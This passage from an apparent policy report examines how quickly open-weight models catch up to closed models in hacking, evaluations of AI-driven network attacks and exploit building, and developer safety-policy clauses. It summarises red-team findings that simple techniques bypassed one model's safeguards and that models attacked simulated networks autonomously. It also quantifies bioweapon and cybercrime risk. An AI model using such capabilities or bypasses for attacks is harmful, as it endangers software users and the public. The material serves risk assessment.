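Researchers can also test a dangerous skill directly by having models carry out a whole simulated attack. One of AISI's test networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. Attacking it requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

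Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's successive estimates, and CAISI has assessed several Chinese models individually.

| Source and date | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of several | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the leaders since January | General ability | 4 months |
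| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. None of these figures is for biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields.

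### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because researchers use different end dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a hacking score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Epoch counts from those releases to October, when it published its estimate, and gets six to seven months. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so counting from release to release, as AISI does, gives four to five months. The shorter figure measures how fast a capability spreads, while the longer one measures how far behind an attacker with the best open-weight model is at the time of the estimate. That lag grows until someone releases a better open-weight model.

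The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they can see, so the private results are probably closer to the truth. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) add in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits models from a particular era, so models of all ages should not be compared on one fixed set. Once a test is too easy, old and new models all score near the top and the lag seems to vanish.

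Developers also tend to report shorter lags for their own models than outsiders do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's estimate of a 3 to 6 month lag for V4, while CAISI found a lag of about 8 months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, so the lag would be zero judging by that test alone.

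An attacker's lag depends on money and equipment. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but at advertised prices a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger. Someone limited to a home computer waits longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models within a year.

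### The evaluation of Kimi K3

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model together. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before anyone could download the model.

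On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then, had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of ten.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing. The most capable models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular likewise found Kimi K3 clearly more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but got no verified solution from it on the company's hardest set of tasks.

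For most attackers, the gap between 17 and 28.5 steps overstates the difference. The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

An average also matters less to an attacker who can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But one success in ten attempts gives only a very rough estimate, and the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The test network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately built in a path through it. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it a way in.

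The evaluation was limited by time and access. CAISI's overall hacking score for Kimi K3 uses only ExploitBench, while its scores for other models use more tasks and cover more kinds of hacking. Even so, the result shows how a release moves the baseline. A new model that averaged 17 steps would have averaged six more than the best open-weight alternative in early July, but no more than the best one after 27 July.

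### What restricting Mythos Preview achieved

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme, so they could find and fix flaws in important software first. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI judged the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but said it was unclear how much it helped in practice with discovering them. On that trend, models would have reached the same level of skill at exploiting flaws in about November 2026.

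The open-weight model GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can also build complete attacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) relays Anthropic's scores. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

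Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the danger of unrestricted models, but Irregular's tests support the same conclusion. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model. The gap is larger over a wider range of hacking tasks. Mythos Preview scores 165 on Epoch's index, five points above GLM-5.3.

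The restriction therefore kept Mythos Preview's abilities from most attackers for no more than four or five months, until GLM-5.3, a similar open-weight model, arrived. The delay may have been shorter for attackers who could get past the safeguards on GPT-5.5, another closed model from April that also made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has measured.

The value of a few months depends on what defenders do with them. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. An article in Lawfare recommends that governments focus on securing public and private systems instead of restricting models. But that work is slow, and a restriction gives defenders more time to do it.

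### The argument from timing

A release that adds harm only until an equally capable model arrives is easier to defend when the lag is short. If that model arrives in L months whatever the developer does, then

Added harm = h × L

Here h is the extra harm per month while attackers have no equal model. The invented example has 0.4 extra successes a year, so the total is 0.13 extra successes if L is four months and 0.27 if L is eight. The recent estimates of L in the table span this range, so the choice of estimate alone can double the total.

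The formula assumes that the release does not change L, but the release may change it through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Suppose a developer releases a closed model whose safeguards limit its contribution to 0.1 successes a year. Six months later, a rival publishes an equally capable open-weight model, which adds the full 0.4 a year. Under the timing argument, the closed release is responsible for only six months of its own contribution, or 0.05 successes. But if the rival relied on distillation and would otherwise have needed a year, the release also brought the open-weight model forward by six months. That adds 0.2 successes, for a total of 0.25, five times the first figure.

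Published lags can't correct for this, because researchers measured them while the leading companies were releasing most of their models. Without those releases, the followers might have been further behind.

There is little evidence about distillation in these models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They did not prove it, and Z.ai did not answer Axios' request for comment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says distillation may be why Kimi K3 is weak at building exploits. This would make sense if safeguards kept followers from seeing the stronger models build them. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview even though Z.ai presumably had no access to it, so a follower may not need to copy a particular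 model to come close to it. Z.ai could still have learned from other strong models that were on sale by then.

The developer may also be wrong about when an equal model will arrive. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone publishes one in six months and a 20% chance that nobody does for three years. The expected wait is then 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 36 = 12 months, twice the most likely wait. If no equal model appeared, a company could tighten access to a closed model but could do nothing about weights it had already published. For this reason, Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write, recommend that open-weight developers act at lower levels of dangerous capability than closed developers.

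The formula also assumes that delay makes no difference once L months have passed. If defenders use the wait to fix flaws, attackers will achieve less even after they get an equal model. Suppose that model would add 0.4 successes a year for two years, and that a six-month head start lets defenders prevent a quarter of them. The fixes would then prevent 0.2 of the 0.8 successes, as many as the six-month delay itself prevents.

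Finding flaws with AI helps defenders only if their fixes reach users quickly. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Using AI to find many more flaws can therefore expose users for a time if the fixes become public before the updates arrive.

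### Giving defenders the model first

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to compare ways of releasing a model that helps both attackers and defenders. In the game, an AI company can release the model to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders alone for a chosen number of weeks. A defender and an attacker then race over the same software flaws.

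The defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and ship it. Users then take nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from a shipped fix. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success, the step takes four weeks on average.

With the paper's probabilities for Mythos Preview, the defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a fix and the attacker needs about 7 to build an exploit. If the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the exploit takes about 12 weeks, and the defender usually finishes first. This gap between the two sides' models protects users. Giving both sides better models speeds up both, and in the game leads to more attacks with almost no benefit to the defender. Withholding the model from everyone also creates no gap, because both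 sides keep the older one.

For Mythos Preview, the best policy in the two-flaw case is to give only defenders access for 24 weeks. This reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with an immediate public release. Landolt and colleagues see Project Glasswing as a real example of this policy. They cite Mozilla, which used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

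The analysis supports letting defenders go first more strongly than it supports a window of 24 weeks. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks. The best window also depends on what each week of delay costs the company, which Landolt and colleagues could not observe, so they chose a value for which the decision was not trivial. GPT-5.1 read benchmark results and estimated the success probabilities in the role of five different security experts. When the researchers varied these estimates at random, a defender-first release remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases.

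The game also leaves out rival developers. Its attacker stays one model behind until the company releases the newer model, but GLM-5.3 arrived less than 24 weeks after Mythos Preview. If another developer is about to publish an equal model, further delay gains little and still costs the company money.

Z.ai also staged its release, but on a much shorter schedule. According to Axios, it first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of testing with these partners, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. In the game, shipping any fix takes at least four weeks. Real companies can sometimes fix an urgent flaw in days, but two weeks is too short to fix hundreds of flaws.

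### When an assessment goes out of date

An assessment made at release compares the model with the alternatives available that week. In the summer of 2026, three models in turn were the strongest open-weight model at hacking: GLM-5.2 from 16 June, Kimi K3 from 27 July and GLM-5.3 from August. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July. A developer that adopted GLM-5.2 as a baseline that day could use it for 19 days before Kimi K3 overtook it.

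The baseline can gain new capabilities as well as improve on existing ones. In July, Kimi K3 built no complete exploits on ExploitBench. In September, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 succeeded in about one attempt in eight. The testers and their set-ups differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, a July assumption that no open-weight model could build a complete exploit would have been wrong within weeks.

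After a model's release, people also learn more about what it can do. Epoch AI published its Firefox result about two months after GLM-5.3 came out. So even an assessment that uses a fixed past year as its baseline goes out of date when someone finds a better way to use the model.

If a developer reassesses the baseline every T months and each assessment takes one month, its figures can be up to T + 1 months old. With a yearly review, they could be 13 months old, which is longer than any lag in the table. Open-weight models might by then be able to do everything the developer still believed was out of attackers' reach. A review every three months keeps the figures to four months old at most, about equal to the shortest of the recent lags. For hacking, developers should probably review the baseline at least that often, and they should also repeat the tests whenever a new open-weight model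 takes the lead.

Automated hacking tests are cheap to repeat. AISI estimates that each run of GLM-5.2 on a simulated network costs about $46, so ten runs cost less than $500, plus the evaluators' time. Biology tests are harder to repeat because laboratory trials are slow, and the models of 2026 already give better advice than the models used in the largest trial.

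## How is measured uplift turned into an estimate of added harm?

If a trial finds that a new model doubles the share of novices who complete a laboratory task, the harm from attacks could rise by much less or much more than that. The task is only part of an attack, few of the people who could carry out an attack would ever try, and one attack can kill more people than all the others combined. An analyst has to quantify each of these factors before using the trial's result to estimate harm.

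### When one step improves

In a hypothetical attack with three steps, 10% of the people who attempt it succeed in the laboratory. Of those, 30% release what they made without getting caught, and 20% of releases cause an outbreak. Suppose a model doubled the laboratory success rate.

| What changes | Calculation | Chance of an outbreak per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.6% |
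| Laboratory success doubles and the other steps stay the same | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 1.2% |
| Laboratory success doubles, but the people who needed the model are worse at the second step | (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1) × 0.2 | 0.8% |
| Laboratory success doubles and the model also helps with the second step | 0.2 × 0.45 × 0.2 | 1.8% |

The overall chance doubles only if success in the laboratory is unrelated to later success and the model changes nothing else. In the third row, people who can do the laboratory work unaided are unusually capable, so they are also good at avoiding the police. Those who needed help are less capable, and only 10% of them get through the second step. A model might also attract new attackers. In the last row, if twice as many people made the attempt, there would be six times as many outbreaks as before.

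Some steps in an attack can be completed in more than one way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hacker who can get into a network by either deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw. If these methods work 30% and 40% of the time, independently, the hacker gets in 58% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.6). Doubling the success rate of deception to 60% raises the total to 76%, an increase of less than a third. An analyst who considers only one method will underestimate what attackers can already do and overestimate the effect of improving that method.

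### From a trial result to expected deaths

Righetti converts his estimates for lone attackers into deaths by multiplying six quantities: the number of people with a given education and enough money, the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people, and the number of deaths if it does.

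He imagines an AI coach and supposes a trial found that it raised the share of science and engineering bachelor's graduates who could make the virus within three months from 1% to 11%. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, and the estimates don't account for any new safeguards.

| | Without advanced AI | With the imagined model |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
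| Chance of such an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people have less training and Righetti thinks such people are less likely to try. Part of the sevenfold increase comes from changes that the imagined trial would not have measured. He doubles the share of people with doctorates who could succeed, raises it tenfold among people without science degrees, and assumes that capable people in the two less trained groups become twice as likely to try. If only the laboratory success of bachelor's graduates changed, his figures would give roughly a threefold increase.

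The number of people who would attempt an attack is especially hard to estimate. Known plots involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million people with science degrees. If attempts were as common as publicly listed American plots to assassinate a president, the rate would be about 0.1 per million. Some answers in a survey of experts and forecasters implied up to 100 per million for people with doctorates, which Righetti considers far too high. He settles on 0.3 for that group, with an interval from 0.03 to 3. The public record is a poor check on these estimates because the police may not publicise a plot they stop. Some specialists told him that the true number of American attempts involving the poison ricin is more than 30 times the public figure.

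Many people who try also give up. Righetti estimates that of those who put in a month's work, 32% would still be working after three months and 8% after a year. But according to the survey, bachelor's graduates who succeed without AI mostly need at least a year. A model that makes success possible within three months therefore helps many more attackers than one that only makes very persistent people more successful. The Active Site trial lasted eight weeks, so it measured the first kind of help better than the second.

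The last quantity, deaths per epidemic, depends heavily on very rare events. Most of the estimates Righetti draws from studies of past epidemics average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. His headline figure of 2,000 deaths a year is the median of his simulations, and rare, very large results can make the average much higher. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, which is common when uncertain factors are multiplied, his interval implies an average of about 9,000 deaths a year.

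Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model. The median expert thought the imagined AI would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.2% to 0.6%, a smaller increase than Righetti estimated. The reviewers had read his estimates first, so their rough agreement with his starting figure is weak evidence that it is right.

### What forecasters expected of the Active Site trial

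The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the Active Site trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares their median predictions with the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
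| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists overestimated the novices most, but their estimate of AI's effect was closer to the trial result. Their two medians imply that AI would multiply success by 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling and the observed ratio was 0.79. The superforecasters judged the difficulty of the tasks better, but there is little sign that they better understood how much AI would help. With 17 virologists and one trial, none of these differences is firmly established.

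Respondents also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the respondents learned the trial's results and answered again. The median fell to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimates, 30 leaving them unchanged and nine raising them. Most of them had expected AI to help novices a lot more than it did, but learning the results changed their view of the overall danger only slightly.

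They also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7%, up from the original 0.3%. If half succeeded with AI, the median would be 1.3%.

A fivefold uplift might only double the risk because much of the risk doesn't come from novices. The survey also counts laboratory accidents, and trained scientists or states could cause an outbreak. If novices accounted for a quarter of the risk, and their part rose fivefold while the rest stayed the same, the total would double (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2). Respondents may instead have thought that many novices who passed the trial would fail at later steps, and the medians alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the twofold figure is a judgement by experts and forecasters about a hypothetical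 trial result, and nobody can yet check whether it is correct.

Experts' answers also depend on the evidence they are asked to imagine. In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert estimated a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected models to match the team after 2030, but the researchers found that they had already done so. Yet the median in the later survey was also 0.3% before respondents saw the trial's results. The two groups and their questions differed somewhat, but experts seem to have reacted less strongly to a real test score than their answers about an imaginary one suggested.

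### A loss model for cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common enough for analysts to estimate losses in money. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and divide it among ten kinds of attack. They group these into five attacker tiers adapted from RAND's levels, from AT1 (low-skilled attackers who make many attempts) to AT5 (states). For each kind, they then estimate how many extra attempts a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would produce if anyone could use it through an online service, and how often those attempts would succeed.

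| Tier and attack | Attempts a year | Success without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success of extra attempts | Loss per success | Added loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: stolen passwords and accounts | 80 million | 10% | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| AT1: common malware | 20 million | 10% | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| AT2: business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
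| AT2: ransomware against smaller firms | 500,000 | 20% | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| AT3: ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | 50% | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| AT3: data theft from large firms | 25,000 | 50% | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| AT4: unknown flaws in well-defended targets | 2,500 | 20% | 5% | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |
| AT4: attacks through software suppliers | 700 | 10% | 5% | 1% | $500 million | $0.18 billion |
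| AT5: disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.01 billion |
| AT5: national-scale attacks | 12 | 10% | 2% | 0.1% | $10 billion | Almost nothing |

The added losses come to $67.9 billion. In the top two tiers, the extra attempts succeed less often than existing ones because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI draws in less skilled people, who mostly fail.

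The 60% in the third tier comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed an attack on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network in six of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so the figure is probably too high for real companies. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the rate by multiplying the chances of success at each phase of an attack, using figures mostly from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and get 8.4%. They do not resolve the sevenfold difference. With the lower rate, the third tier would add about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

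Most of the $67.9 billion does not depend on the result of that test. By the same calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, and one as capable as GPT-5.5, which completed it twice in ten attempts, would add $55.9 billion. The $67.9 billion is therefore closer to an estimate of what AI as a whole adds than of what one release adds. If attackers already had open access to GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview would add $12 billion.

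The model also leaves out a large effect that would raise the estimate. It applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, although existing attackers could use the same AI. If their success rates in the first three tiers rose to the same levels, they would cause a further $96.5 billion in losses, for a total of about $164 billion. Clymer and colleagues held the number of attempts fixed and let AI improve them, whereas this model adds attempts without improving the existing ones. A full estimate needs to include both the extra attempts and the improvement to existing ones.

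The estimate also leaves out the effect of AI that helps defenders. Anterola and colleagues test this by assuming that defensive AI prevents half the added losses in the two lowest tiers, which reduces the total to $43.1 billion. If it prevented all the added losses in those tiers, the total would be about $18 billion.

### Comparing releases with a $1 billion benchmark

The same model could do more or less harm depending on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues assume that publishing the weights would double the added losses in every tier, and that safety filters would roughly halve them. They also assume that if the company admitted only vetted users, the share of added losses remaining would range from 0.1% in the lowest tier to 9% in the highest. The next table gives the results for three estimates of current cybercrime costs, which span the 90% interval around the $500 billion figure.

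| How the model is released | Existing losses of $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public online service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
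| Inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Each estimate of added harm is proportional to the assumed existing losses, so it is ten times higher at the top of the assumed range than at the bottom. Across the whole range, the estimates for all three public releases exceed $1 billion a year, and those for the two restricted releases do not.

A public service would fail to meet the benchmark even if existing losses were far lower still. In 2024 the FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses, which is certainly an undercount of the world total. Even with that figure, the model would give added losses of about $2.3 billion. A public service would meet the benchmark only if existing losses were below about $7.4 billion.

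The table makes the result look more robust than it is, because it varies only one input. In the calculation, a public service raises cybercrime losses by 13.6%, a figure that depends mainly on the assumed number of extra attempts. An increase above the 0.2% needed to reach $1 billion is quite plausible, but the calculation does not measure it. The conclusion about vetted access is less robust. With existing losses of $500 billion, it would change if just over three times as much harm got past vetting as Anterola and colleagues assume, and they have no measurements of how well vetting works. They also don't account for substitution, so they count harm as prevented even when a blocked attacker could use a similar open-weight model instead.

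The $1 billion benchmark, taken from California's law SB 53, is a loose fit. The law refers to damage from a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Two million extra thefts of $10,000 each would cost $20 billion, though none would be a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and do not base their proposed safety threshold on the dollar figures. They propose stronger safeguards once an AI model can reliably be shown to complete the simulated attack at all.

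### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

A new trial for every model would take too long. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose predicting a model's uplift from its scores on benchmarks, using results from earlier trials. Their measure of uplift, U, is people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. The prediction has the form

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

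Here each B is a benchmark score and each β is a weight. Researchers would fit the weights to completed trials, then enter a new model's scores to predict its uplift. They would run a new trial only as a spot check, or if the predicted uplift crossed a set limit.

The formula needs many comparable trials, and few exist. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues lists only nine numerical ratios for biological tasks, from 0.94 to 2.5. Three of them are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had ratios of 2.1 and 1.5 in trials of attack planning and 1.32 in a virology trial. Its benchmark scores are the same in every trial, so the formula would predict the same ratio for all three. Part of the spread is chance, and part comes from differences between the tasks and participants. With so few results, researchers can't tell how much comes from each, let alone estimate separate weights for several benchmarks.

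The laboratory evidence is a harder test. METR notes that o3, which novices could use in the Active Site trial, had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions. A formula fitted to the written trials would probably have predicted that AI would raise novices' success by half or more. The trial did not support that prediction, but it was too small to refute it.

Adding laboratory results to the data would help, but they accumulate slowly. Participants in that trial could switch between models, so it provides roughly one data point for a whole generation of AI. At two large trials a year, the rate its organiser recommends, researchers would need five years to collect ten data points. By then, many of the benchmarks would be too easy to distinguish new models from old ones. For now, benchmarks are more useful for choosing which models to test in a trial than for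 replacing the trial.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses expert judgement where data are missing. Experts estimate how a given benchmark score would change each factor in a risk model, and a simulation combines their estimates and their uncertainty. This can be done today, but the results may be inaccurate. In Parry and colleagues' survey, most experts and forecasters had expected AI to help more than it did in a real trial.

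Both methods also assume that uplift on a safe task predicts uplift on a dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing this by scoring how similar tasks are and checking whether results on one predict results on others like it. Researchers could run this test on pairs of harmless tasks but never on the attack itself, so they would still have to judge how well the closest safe task predicts uplift on the attack.

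### Which inputs are measured

The biology and cybersecurity estimates depend on different mixtures of measurement, expert judgement and assumption.

| Input | Biology: Righetti | Cybersecurity: Anterola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of possible attackers or attempts | US statistics on graduates, scaled up to the world by judgement | Assumed, so that losses add up to $500 billion |
| Success without AI | Expert judgement, which the Active Site trial can partly check | Assumed in the same way |
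| Success with AI | Assumed for an imaginary model | Measured on a simulated network for AT3, assumed for the rest |
| How many people try | Judgement, guided by records of other rare crimes | Extra attempts assumed |
| Harm | Deaths in natural epidemics | Total estimated from victim surveys and security spending, division between attacks assumed |
| Effect of restricting access | Left out | Assumed |

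Anterola and colleagues decline to give a figure for biology. They argue that new incident data can correct a bad estimate in cybersecurity, but that a biological estimate can't be checked this way because there have been no successful modern attacks of the relevant kind. They would measure uplift mainly at the steps that still stop nearly everyone, such as laboratory work and releasing the biological agent.

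Righetti accepts that the evidence is thin but thinks explicit numbers help people find where they disagree. His own model supports this, because its high estimate of how many people with doctorates would attempt an attack in a given year is 100 times its low estimate. Even a perfect laboratory trial would therefore leave the annual risk very uncertain. Some of the missing evidence may already be in government files on plots that never became public.

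## What happens when developers measure risk against each other's models?

If attackers can already get equally good help from a rival's model, a developer can argue that strict safeguards on its own model protect hardly anyone. Several companies have put this argument into their safety policies, in clauses that let them relax safeguards when a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues surveyed safety policies for GovAI in October 2025. Of the thirteen organisations that had published one, at least six took competitors' models into account. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described most directly when their safeguards might change.

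### The clauses in 2025

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and the company promised to consult governments before using it. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and to press the US government for regulation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it also promised to keep its safeguards more conservative than the other developer's.

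OpenAI added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, reasoning that its own safeguards would reduce the risk less if a rival's model were poorly protected. Before relaxing them, OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that the rival's model is dangerous and less protected, and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It also has to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

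Competitors' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Its Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether a new model's safeguards are good enough, routinely considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI's promises cover the competitor clause but not this routine assessment, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a release without any announcement.

Google DeepMind's clause concerns security against theft of a model's weights. Under version 3.0 of its policy, from September 2025, the company may lower the security level for a model if public models with weaker security have similar abilities. Thieves have little reason to steal a model if they can get an equivalent one more easily. Google DeepMind adds that some measures do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them. Version 3.0 replaced a stricter condition in the policy's previous version,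 quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, that the comparable models "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks".

### The policies in late 2026

Anthropic removed its clause when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company previously planned strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts from a lower level and will add stronger safeguards if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. It did not weaken any safeguards already in place, and it promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.

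The change in starting point could matter a lot. If two companies both followed Anthropic's old rule, each would begin with strong safeguards and neither would have grounds to relax them. If both followed the new rule and neither had a clear lead, each could keep the weaker safeguards while waiting for the other to improve. But if there were also a third, careless company, the old rule would have let both relax too. Anthropic considers this case more realistic, and says that a developer that paused alone would let those with the weakest protections set the pace.

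Anthropic can still use competitors' models to justify its own, but its July 2026 policy sets conditions. If it believes AI is creating a high risk across the industry and goes ahead partly because others would create much of that risk anyway, it must publish its reasoning. The explanation must cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to promote regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve. Ordinarily, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision.

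Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They point out that the old clause would have given the company an incentive to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. That incentive still exists, though the company now has to make the argument more publicly. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

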